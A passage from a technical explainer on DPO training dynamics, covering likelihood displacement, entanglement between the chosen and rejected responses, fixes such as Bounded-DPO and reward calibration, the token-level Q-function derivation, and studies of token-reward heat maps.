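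The sign of the inner product depends on the even spread. If the policy put 0.9 on some third token and 0.01 on each of these two, the inner product would be about $+0.79\lVert h \rVert^2$, because both gradients would push the third token down. The chosen token would still rise, because the squared norm of its gradient would be larger, at about $1.79\lVert h \rVert^2$.

The same result holds at the last position of two longer responses that differ only there. It doesn't guarantee that the probability of the whole chosen response rises, because the step also changes weights that the shared opening depends on. According to the paper, a long opening makes that probability more likely to fall. But in this model, the update changes only the output weights of the two contrasting tokens. If neither token occurs in the opening, an opening position matters only to the extent that the policy gave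 the two tokens different probabilities there. For "The answer is", where neither number is a likely next word until the end, the effect should be small.

A pair that differs in the middle and then continues with the same words behaves differently. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) had already argued this in *Smaug*, after observing that chosen responses lost probability when the two responses were only a few edits apart. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* recounts their argument, which assumes that the chosen context makes each later shared word at least as likely as the rejected context does, and makes no alternative word more likely. A shared word then has a smaller logit gradient in the chosen response than in the rejected one, so the downward push from the rejected response is stronger than the upward push from the chosen one.

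The later paper turns this into a result for each position. It treats the logits as the trainable parameters and combines the two responses' gradients position by position. In effect, an update carries over completely between the same position in the two responses and doesn't reach any other position. In units of $\eta c$, the changes in the chosen response are:

- zero for tokens before the difference;
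- $1 + \pi(b) - \pi(a)$ for the differing token, where $a$ is the chosen token and $b$ the rejected one, which is never negative;
- zero or negative for every shared token after the difference.

The theorem does not imply that the whole chosen response becomes less likely after every small edit, because the gain on the edited token can be larger than the losses on later tokens. In the earlier example, the full stop had probability 0.95 after "8" and 0.90 after "12". If all the remaining probability is on one alternative, then by the theorem the chosen full stop changes by −0.005. If "8" and "12" are equally likely, "8" gains 1. It would take about 200 such full stops to cancel that gain.

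### Tests on sentiment labels and summaries

The 2024 experiments in *A Common Pitfall* checked these predictions with GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model. The researchers first fine-tuned it on a task that asks whether a tweet is positive or negative, then ran DPO with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. They varied the words around the label:

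| Format | Chosen response | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." | Rises |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | Falls |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Falls further |

In the single-token format, the cosine similarity between the two responses' gradients (their inner product divided by both norms) soon became negative. With a suffix it was positive, and it was larger with the longer suffix. The researchers also compared gradients token by token in a fourth format, "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." The similarity between "positive" and "negative" was below zero, while the similarity between identical words was much higher and in some cases close to one.

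These signs and rankings agree with the theorems, but the threshold does not. In both suffix formats, the probability of the chosen response fell even though the inner product stayed below the level at which the first-order formula predicts a fall. The researchers suggest that the approximation was too loose. The experiment therefore supports the claim that shared words couple the two responses, but it does not confirm that the formula can predict when a response's probability will fall.

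On Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response in Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B. Losses with an added term for the chosen response consistently raised that response's probability. This agrees with the formula, although a term designed to raise that probability should do so under almost any theory.

### Displacement with one-token responses

Shared suffixes cannot be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one-token responses, which have no suffix. Their prompts contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt and repeated this with ten prompts.

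The preferred token's probability dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, while spelling variants such as "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. Results were similar for models trained without the fine-tuning step.

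This seems to contradict the theorem that a single chosen token must rise. The difference lies in the frozen hidden state. Write $u_v$ for the *unembedding* of vocabulary item $v$, the vector that the output layer multiplies with the hidden state to get that item's logit. If the hidden state can change as well as the output weights, the chosen token's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\big(1 - \pi(a) + \pi(b)\big)\lVert h \rVert^2 + \Big\langle u_a - \sum_v \pi(v)\,u_v,\; u_a - u_b \Big\rangle$$

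The $\lVert h \rVert^2$ term comes from the output weights. It is never negative, and it is the only term when the hidden states are frozen. The inner product comes from the change in the hidden state and can be negative. Razin and colleagues show that closer alignment between the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens pushes the change in the preferred token's log-probability downwards.

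The same calculation helps explain why "Yes" gains. The loss gradient at this position acts on only two logits, but all the logits are computed from the hidden state. The update moves the hidden state along $u_a - u_b$, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points in that direction. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of the meaning they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with refusal or disagreement.

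### A similarity score for longer responses

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues treat the hidden states themselves as trainable parameters and derive a score from the resulting formula. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over the positions of the chosen and rejected responses. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

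This score is the entanglement expression for the chosen response, with its sign reversed and summed hidden states in place of gradients, so it needs only a forward pass. A higher score predicts a larger fall in that response's likelihood. The full formula also multiplies each pair of hidden states by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the predicted distributions. The score sets every coefficient to one because most were positive in the models and datasets tested, so it ignores whether two positions contain matching or competing tokens.

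To test the score, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by it, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a separate model on each subset. The higher a subset's score, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, and in subsets with low scores it rose. Edit distance, which the *Smaug* argument suggests as a warning sign, did not predict displacement, and the chosen responses gained probability at almost all of its percentiles. This counts against edit distance as a general diagnostic for natural data. The theorem about pairs that differ in one word could still hold, since such pairs may be rare in a dataset of independently written answers.

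Part of the score's success may come from response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive. If all hidden states were the same unit vector, the score for preferred and rejected responses of $T_w$ and $T_l$ tokens would be $T_w(T_l - T_w)$, which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses, so the researchers used a length-normalized version when they later filtered data.

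### Safety training that reduced refusals

The main experiment tested whether displacement could defeat the purpose of training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, and used DPO only to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled the responses as refusals or non-refusals, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, the researchers used a reward model to choose between them. They trained on 85% of the prompts and kept the rest for testing.

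| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the test prompts showed similar drops. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs resembled "No" against "Never". DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal in each of these pairs, and the preferred refusals lost probability as well.

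Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. The filter also changes what the labels teach, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of displacement. Low-scoring pairs more often contrast a refusal with a compliant answer, which rewards refusal directly, while a pair of two refusals mostly rewards one wording over another. Even so, the experiment shows how badly response-level labels can assign credit when both responses share the desired behavior.

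### Why average token rewards must fall

Rafailov and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve gradients. Take the average token reward at some position, weighting each possible token by its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$$

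The *KL divergence* on the right measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so any departure from the reference model makes the average token reward negative.

This constrains only the average log-ratio, so the log-ratio of an individual token can still be positive. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, and training raises the preferred token to 0.8 and lowers the other to 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22 even though the preferred token has become more likely.

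Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument from the average to chosen responses by noting that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO. If the reference model has learned their distribution, the chosen responses are typical samples from it, and their average reward must fall. In a 2024 experiment with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, the rewards of both chosen and rejected responses declined during DPO when the model had first been fine-tuned this way. Without that fine-tuning, the average reward had little trend and the chosen rewards stayed above zero.

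The identity is also informative when the reference model writes both responses and a judge then picks the better one, as in the refusal experiment. For new pairs of this kind, the two responses' rewards must average $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, where the divergence is now between distributions over whole responses. Their difference is the margin, so

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y_w)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[m] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

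The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls once $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$ exceeds half the average margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an average margin of 2, the divergence must exceed 10. The equation is only approximate for pairs the policy trained on, because the policy has adapted to those particular samples.

Rafailov and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the entanglement formulas. At the start of training, the KL divergence and its slope are both zero, so the identity predicts no average change from a very small first step. The entanglement formulas describe the first-order change in one pair, which can be positive or negative. As the policy moves further from the reference model, the divergence grows and its effect on the average becomes important. The remaining disagreement is over whether fine-tuning on chosen responses causes displacement. This fine-tuning can make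 displacement unavoidable on average, but the one-token experiments with base models show that displacement also occurs without it.

### Changing the balance between the responses

In 2025, Cho and colleagues traced the problem to the shape of the loss. DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability goes to zero, whatever the chosen response's probability is, provided it stays above zero. The gradients determine whether training reduces the loss in this way.

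To limit how far the chosen response's probability can fall, Bounded-DPO replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The mixture cannot reach zero, so lowering the rejected response's probability eventually does little to reduce the loss. If the policy has weight $\lambda$ in the mixture and the loss on a pair never increases, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

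*Smaug* proposed a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. In the form that Cho and colleagues give, a penalty weight of 50 makes the chosen response's coefficient 51 times the rejected one's while the penalty applies. A ratio this large can make the rejected response more likely too, as the earlier numerical example shows. Let $c_w$ and $c_l$ be separate coefficients for the chosen and rejected responses, in place of DPO's single $c$. With squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen response rises only if $c_w/c_l$ is above 5/4, and the rejected response falls only if the ratio is below 9/5. Both responses therefore fall at DPO's ratio of 1 and rise at a ratio of 51.

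Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, call the range between these limits the disentanglement band. Across several models and losses, they found that the two responses' gradients usually had a positive cosine similarity, which narrows the band. Their method, reward calibration, sets the ratio to $\lVert g_l \rVert / \lVert g_w \rVert$, which *A Common Pitfall* had suggested in 2024. In the example, the ratio becomes 1.5. The chosen response's log-probability then rises by about 0.8 and the rejected one's falls by about 1.2, so the gap between them grows by 2 instead of 3. Every token within a response still has the same coefficient. The method saves computation by estimating the norms from the output layer or the last trainable adapter layers, and it smooths the ratio over training steps.

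With calibration, the probability of the chosen response more often held steady while that of the rejected response fell, in models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters. The effect on benchmark scores was less consistent. For Qwen2.5-7B trained with DPO, the average over six benchmarks rose from 44.80 to 45.28, a small gain given standard errors of up to about 3 points on individual benchmarks.

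Calibration raised Mistral-7B's average from 24.26 to 36.44, but much of that gain came from tests that the uncalibrated run had failed. The uncalibrated model scored 22.70 on ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions on which guessing would score about 25. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it scored 37.60, nearly the same as the calibrated model's 38.21. A general loss of good answers should have lowered both scores, so displacement alone does not easily explain why the model failed on ARC but not on GSM8K.

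## The derivation of DPO as a token-level Q-function

DPO's gradient describes how training changes a policy, but not what the trained policy's token rewards mean. Rafailov and colleagues proposed an interpretation by deriving the DPO loss a second time, treating each token as a separate decision. At the optimum of that decision problem, a token's reward measures how much the token raised or lowered the value of the response so far.

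### Each token as a decision

A *Markov decision process* is the standard description of a task with successive choices. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for reaching the next state, and a reward for each action. For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$. Appending $y_t$ to the current state gives the next state, so transitions are deterministic. The response ends when the model generates the end marker, and there are no rewards after that.

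The text only grows, so the model can never return to an earlier state. The states form a tree with the prompt at the root and the complete responses at the leaves.

Write $R(s_t, y_t)$ for the *step reward*, the part of the judge's hidden score that belongs to one token. It differs from the token reward $r_t$, which comes from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model. RLHF usually sets the step reward to zero until the last token, which receives the reward model's whole score. The derivation allows any schedule of step rewards. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the sum of a response's step rewards as its reward, and that the policy maximizes

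$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( R(s_t, y_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \right)\right]$$

This is the RLHF objective with the penalty split into one term per token.

### The best policy and its Q-function

The *Q-function* $Q(s, y)$ is the expected future reward after choosing token $y$ in state $s$, and the *value function* $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$. Both assume the policy acts optimally from then on and subtract its future penalties for departing from the reference model.

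If $Q$ is known, choosing the distribution over the next token is the problem RLHF poses for whole responses, with tokens in place of responses and $Q$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,y) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,v)/\beta}$$

To check this, take any distribution $\pi$ over the next token. Its expected $Q$ minus its penalty equals $V(s) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$. The divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so no distribution can do better than $\pi^*$.

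Researchers call this policy *soft-optimal* because it favors good tokens without always choosing the best one. The value is also a soft average. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that an average of this form lies between the reference model's ordinary average and the maximum. It approaches the ordinary average as beta grows and the maximum as beta shrinks.

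The *Bellman equation* connects each state to the next:

$$Q(s_t, y_t) = R(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1})$$

The value of a finished response is zero, so $Q$ for the last token is the step reward. Working backwards from the last token of every possible response gives every earlier $V$ and $Q$, so each reward function has exactly one Q-function. We can also recover the reward from $Q$, because $R(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ and $V$ depends only on $Q$. Rafailov and colleagues state this one-to-one correspondence as Lemma 1.

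Rafailov and colleagues' notation differs in that it includes $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)$ in $Q$, which leaves $V$ unchanged but makes the optimal policy a plain softmax of $Q/\beta$. A language model's logits multiplied by $\beta$ are then a Q-function, and they conclude that every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward function. This includes a network with random weights, so the result alone does not connect the reward function to human preferences.

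### The starting value cancels

Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ in the formula for the step reward gives

$$R(s_t, y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

The first token subtracts $V(s_2)$ and the second adds it back. All the intermediate values cancel in this way, which mathematicians call a telescoping sum. Only the value of the prompt remains:

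$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, y_t) = V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The starting value $V(x)$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference for the same reason as in the original derivation. Replacing the optimal policy with the trainable one gives the margin $m$ and the ordinary DPO loss.

The cancellation requires both responses to run to the end. If training code cuts a response off at a length limit, the value of its last state stays in the sum, but the DPO loss omits it. The cancellation also depends on deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the Bellman equation would use the average value of the possible next states, which would generally not match the value of the state that occurred.

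Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, extend the result to any decision process with a random starting state and deterministic transitions. They describe DPO as implicitly minimizing *Bellman error*, the amount by which a candidate Q-function violates the Bellman equation.

### A response of two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and every response is two tokens long. Beta is 1, and the reference model gives each token probability 0.5 at both positions. The judge gives no step reward for the first token. The reward at the end of the response is ln 4 (1.386) for AA, ln 2 (0.693) for AB, and 0 for BA and BB.

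Working backwards, the value after a first A is ln(½·4 + ½·2) = ln 3, or 1.099. The value after a first B is ln(½·1 + ½·1) = 0. The starting value is therefore ln(½·3 + ½·1) = ln 2, or 0.693.

| Response | End reward | Token reward, first token | Token reward, second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.386 | 0.405 | 0.288 | 0.693 |
| AB | 0.693 | 0.405 | −0.405 | 0 |
| BA | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
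| BB | 0 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

The first A receives a credit of ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405 because it leads to better endings, although the judge gives no reward at that point. The second A receives ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.288. Together they equal 0.693, the end reward of 1.386 minus the starting value of 0.693. In AB, the second token receives −0.405, which cancels the first A's credit, even though the response has a positive end reward.

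The optimal policy chooses A first with probability 0.75 and then chooses A again with probability 2/3, so it writes AA half the time. The formula for whole responses gives the same result.

*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) interprets a token's advantage as the change in the log-likelihood of a successful outcome when the reference model writes the rest. Suppose AA always succeeds, AB succeeds half the time, and BA and BB each succeed a quarter of the time, which matches the rewards in the example up to a constant. The reference model's chance of success is then 50% at the start, 75% after a first A and 100% after AA. The advantage is therefore log(75/50) = 0.405 for the first A and log(100/75) = 0.288 for the second.

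### Theorem 1 and the undetermined step rewards

Rearranging the formula for the step reward gives the token reward of the optimal policy:

$$r_t = R(s_t, y_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

A token reward is thus the true step reward plus the change in value. The *advantage*, $Q - V$, measures how much higher a token's value is than the value of the state in which the model chose it.

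The formula is also an example of *potential-based shaping*, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each step reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves preferences between complete responses unchanged. The added terms telescope, leaving only the potentials at the start and end. The starting potential is the same for both responses, and the final potential adds nothing if it is zero for every finished response.

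Their Theorem 1 states that, for any reference policy and any positive $\beta$, every class of reward functions consistent with the Bradley-Terry model contains a reward of the form $\beta \log \pi - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, with zero value at the end of a response. DPO can therefore represent the optimal policy for any schedule of step rewards if the network is flexible enough.

This generality also limits what we can infer from token rewards. A second judge might give a reward of ln 2 as soon as the first A appears and another ln 2 if a second A follows. Each response's total reward is the same as before, so the two judges have the same preferences over every pair, and no number of comparisons between whole responses could distinguish them. The token rewards of the optimal policy are again 0.405 and 0.288, although the second judge values the two tokens equally and the first gave a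 reward only at the end.

An ordinary reward model constrains credit across tokens even less. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give partial responses arbitrary scores. In their example, all the reward falls on the last token, so if the model were used to guide generation one token at a time, the reference model alone would determine every earlier token.

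DPO avoids this arbitrariness because its token probabilities must add up to one. The average of $e^{r_t/\beta}$ under the reference model must therefore equal 1 in every state. The first judge's step rewards violate this condition, since the average after a first A is 3. Only one schedule in each class, the advantage, satisfies it. The preferences fix the totals up to a constant for the prompt, and the softmax determines how to divide them among the tokens.

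*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) presents a related theorem that DPO learns an optimal token-level estimate of the response's reward. The theorem assumes that the response's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. But putting the whole reward on the last token also satisfies this assumption, so it cannot show which tokens mattered to the judge.

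### How the reference model and beta move credit

The advantage measures how much better or worse a token is than expected, and that expectation depends on the reference model and beta. Every row of the table uses the first judge's end rewards, and only the reference model and beta change.

| Setting | First A | A after A | B after A | First B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 1, reference uniform | 0.405 | 0.288 | −0.405 | −0.693 |
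| Beta 1, reference gives A 90% after A | 0.460 | 0.051 | −0.642 | −0.875 |
| Beta 1, reference gives A 10% after A | 0.318 | 0.598 | −0.095 | −0.470 |
| Beta 0.1, reference uniform | 0.069 | 0.069 | −0.624 | −1.248 |

The first token receives nearly all the credit for AA when the reference model almost always follows A with another A. With the same scores from the judge, the second token receives most of the credit when the reference model rarely does so.

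A small beta makes positive and negative credit unequal. A token's reward can't exceed beta times the log of one over its reference probability, because a probability can't exceed one. At a beta of 0.1, the reward for a token with a reference probability of 0.5 is at most 0.069, while the penalty for a bad token has no such limit.

The same effect complicates the *Frankenstein* example. Suppose a response earns 1 for the correct year and 0 for the wrong one, and the reference model gives "1818" a 1% chance and "1828" a 99% chance. With a beta of 1, the token reward of "1828" is only −0.017. The error was already almost certain, so most of the penalty falls on the earlier wording that committed the response to giving a date. With a beta of 0.1, the unlikely correct answer contributes much more to the value, and "1828" receives −0.54. Checking whether the most heavily penalized token is the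 false word may therefore give different results for two policies that are each optimal for their beta.

### Redistributing a reward model's score

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning. Each token's reward is the reward model's score for the text up to and including that token, minus its score for the text before it. These rewards sum to the score of the whole response minus the score of the prompt alone. This is potential-based shaping with the scores of partial responses as the potential.

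In an appendix, they argue that DPO can implicitly perform "any type of reward redistribution". They write the policy's probability for each token as the reference probability times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, divided by a normalizing term $Z_t$, where $\Delta$ is the change in score. Solving for $\Delta$ and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss if the $Z_t$ terms cancel.

$Z_t$ sums over the possible next tokens after a particular partial response, so it generally differs between the two responses. Li and colleagues write it as a function of the prompt alone, which would make it cancel. In the two-token example, a reward model that scores both partial responses at 0 gives a $Z_t$ of 3 after A and 1 after B. The resulting policy chooses its first token at random, and AA leads BB by 0.288 instead of 1.386.

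The terms do cancel if the reward model's score for each partial response equals that response's value $V$. Rashid and colleagues show that training on complete responses doesn't guarantee this. Many redistributions of the reward share the same optimal policy, as Li and colleagues say, but that policy's token rewards correspond to only one of them.

Their experiments also illustrate that the way reward is distributed over a response can affect the result of training, even when the optimal policy is the same. With LLaMA-7B on the question-answering dataset Nectar, ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward at the end reached an average reward-model score of 1.455. *RED* reached 3.475, while a method that divides the reward according to attention weights reached −0.428. All three methods give a response the same total reward, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt, so in theory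 they have the same optimal policy.

*RED* also added random noise to the token rewards and adjusted the last one to keep the total unchanged. Its method still outperformed the single end reward when the noise varied as much as the response's own token rewards. An improvement in the trained model is therefore weak evidence that the credit went to the right tokens.

### What one comparison leaves open

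Theorem 1 concerns what DPO can represent. To see what training finds, suppose the data for the two-token example compare only AA with BB, and the judge prefers AA 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the margin is ln 4, or 1.386, and many policies have that margin:

| Policy | AA, first token | AA, second token | BB, first token | BB, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 0.405 | 0.288 | −0.693 | 0 |
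| All credit on first tokens | 0.470 | 0 | −0.916 | 0 |
| All credit on second tokens | 0 | 0.470 | 0 | −0.916 |
| Gradient descent from the reference | 0.356 | 0.184 | −0.558 | −0.289 |

All four policies have the same loss. The last row shows the policy reached by very small gradient steps from the reference model, with separate logits for each context. The first position receives the strongest update because A and B are direct alternatives there in the same context. Gradient descent also penalizes the second B in BB, although BA and BB are equally good, so the choice between them should receive no credit.

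If the data compared all four responses often enough, the true optimum would be the only solution. A real model has too many possible responses to compare them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ sequences of 200 tokens. The value of a partial response depends on all its possible endings, so DPO has to generalize from a tiny sample of them. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true reward's advantage.

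A Q-function can be consistent without being correct, as a result from Yuan and colleagues makes clear. Write $r_\theta(y)$ for the total of a response's token rewards. For any policy, the token rewards up to position $t$ satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right]$$

The right side is the soft average of the policy's own total reward over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. The equation holds because the policy's probabilities for the possible endings add up to one. It doesn't depend on the training objective, so a policy trained with another loss has a Q-function in the same sense. The policy in the last row of the table also satisfies the equation, since the soft average after a first A is 0.356, which is the reward of that token.

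*Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the view that DPO restricts the learned reward to optimal advantage functions. This is correct, but these are advantages under the reward that the policy implies. They are advantages under the judge's reward only if DPO has learned the judge's preferences over complete responses, including responses absent from the data.

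### Conditions for reaching the right optimum

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyzes DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimization. DPO finds the optimal policy if the policy network can express it and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the network can't express the optimal policy, DPO may find a worse policy than RLHF would with an accurate reward model. In some cases, collecting new comparisons from the current policy does not close the gap.

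The choice of pairs also matters when the network is restricted. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a three-response example in which the learned reward depends on how often each pair appears in the data, even when the data cover all the responses and the number of comparisons is unlimited. An unrestricted policy could match all the reward differences at once, so these frequencies would not change its optimum.

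Poor coverage can also persist when DPO repeatedly samples new responses. Xie and colleagues construct a problem with two actions in which the reference model rarely chooses the better one, so the policy seldom produces the example it needs to learn from. For small $\beta$, the number of rounds online DPO may need grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. Under their bound, it can remain well below the optimum for about 134,000 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.01.

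The preference model matters because the sizes of the rewards are inferred from disagreement in the labels. If a judge prefers AA to BB 80% of the time, the implied reward difference is 1.386, but if the judge always prefers AA, the labels imply only that the difference is positive. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) also finds that preferences based on summed rewards do not identify the reward function unless preference rates carry information about the rewards' relative sizes.

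UltraFeedback pairs record only which response won, so a flexible policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin. The size of the token rewards therefore depends on when training stops. Their ranking can also change during a run. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the absolute size of their rewards at different checkpoints of a DPO run. The ranking moved closer to the final one over time, but the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the final top 20%.

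Theory is little help in predicting how training moves the model from the reference model to the optimum. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) splits DPO's reward into token rewards, as Rafailov and colleagues do, but calls strong guarantees for multi-token responses "highly non-trivial".

Good credit assignment is still possible when only whole responses are labeled. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, assuming good coverage, reinforcement learning from outcome labels needs no more data than learning from step labels, up to a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That factor can be large for long responses. If it were quadratic, it would be 250,000 for 500 tokens.

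Shi and colleagues identify a weakness specific to DPO when only a few features determine the reward, as when one false date spoils an otherwise good answer. They construct a task with $d$ features, of which $k$ matter, where DPO's estimation error from $n$ samples is at least on the order of $d/n$. A separate reward model that limits the number of features it uses can reduce the error to about $(k \log d)/n$. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the second figure is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. Standard reward models do not impose this limit, so their advantage over DPO may be much smaller in practice.

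## Token rewards observed in trained models

The derivation explains what the token rewards of an optimal policy mean. A real policy is trained on only a limited number of pairs, so researchers have to inspect it to see whether its rewards fall on the tokens a reader would blame. Papers usually show the result as a heat map, with each token colored by its reward.

### Heat maps of single responses

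Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on pairs of Reddit summaries, then planted errors in correct summaries. In their main example, a job applicant received an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. The doctored summary changes the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. Both errors stand out on a heat map of token rewards, while the other tokens keep roughly the rewards they had in the correct summary. The errors also stand out in two more doctored summaries in the appendix, one with a false "busted knee" and one with a false "iPhone". In all three cases the correct summary had the higher total reward.

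Because the researchers planted the errors, they know exactly where to look. But some of the agreement between the two versions is automatic, because tokens before the edit have the same context in both and so get identical rewards whatever the model has learned. Only the later tokens test whether the effect of an error stays local. The "management position" provides such a test, and the model still highlights it even with the false salary earlier in the context. Rafailov and colleagues see this as a promising sign that DPO can combine lessons from different training examples. They call their observations qualitative and ask for a larger study.

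The errors are also blatant. An offer of 250k contradicts a figure in the post and would be improbable in any summary of it. The token reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes some of the effect of improbability but perhaps not all of it. A useful control would be a harmless edit that is equally improbable, such as the correct salary in an odd format. If the odd format stood out as much as the false salary, the heat map would be marking improbable text rather than errors.

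*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a second, quite different heat map, for one UltraFeedback pair held out of training. The prompt asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order, and for the first number in the new arrangement. DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across the tokens. Several wrong tokens in the rejected response, including "13", received lower rewards, so there was some credit assignment, but it was weak. *SparsePO* (2024), which learns masks over tokens, describes another pattern, with isolated high values.

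Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, looked at solutions to GSM8K word problems. In their main example, DPO gave large rewards to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer, but not to amounts such as "$7" and "$133" that mattered to the solution. Later papers sometimes describe this finding as credit on "punctuation and line breaks", but the original criticism is about line breaks.

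| Study | Responses | Examples shown | DPO's token rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Reddit summaries with planted errors | 3 pairs | Errors stand out |
| Jiang and colleagues | UltraFeedback answers | 1 pair | Nearly uniform, lower on some wrong tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | GSM8K solutions | 1 in the main text, 9 more figures in the appendix | High on line breaks, low on key amounts |

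With so few examples, the heat maps can show that a pattern occurs but not how often. They may also conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues standardized their rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before coloring them. Suppose four tokens have rewards of 0.010, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.014, which most readers would call nearly uniform. After standardization they become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and the fourth token looks like an outlier.

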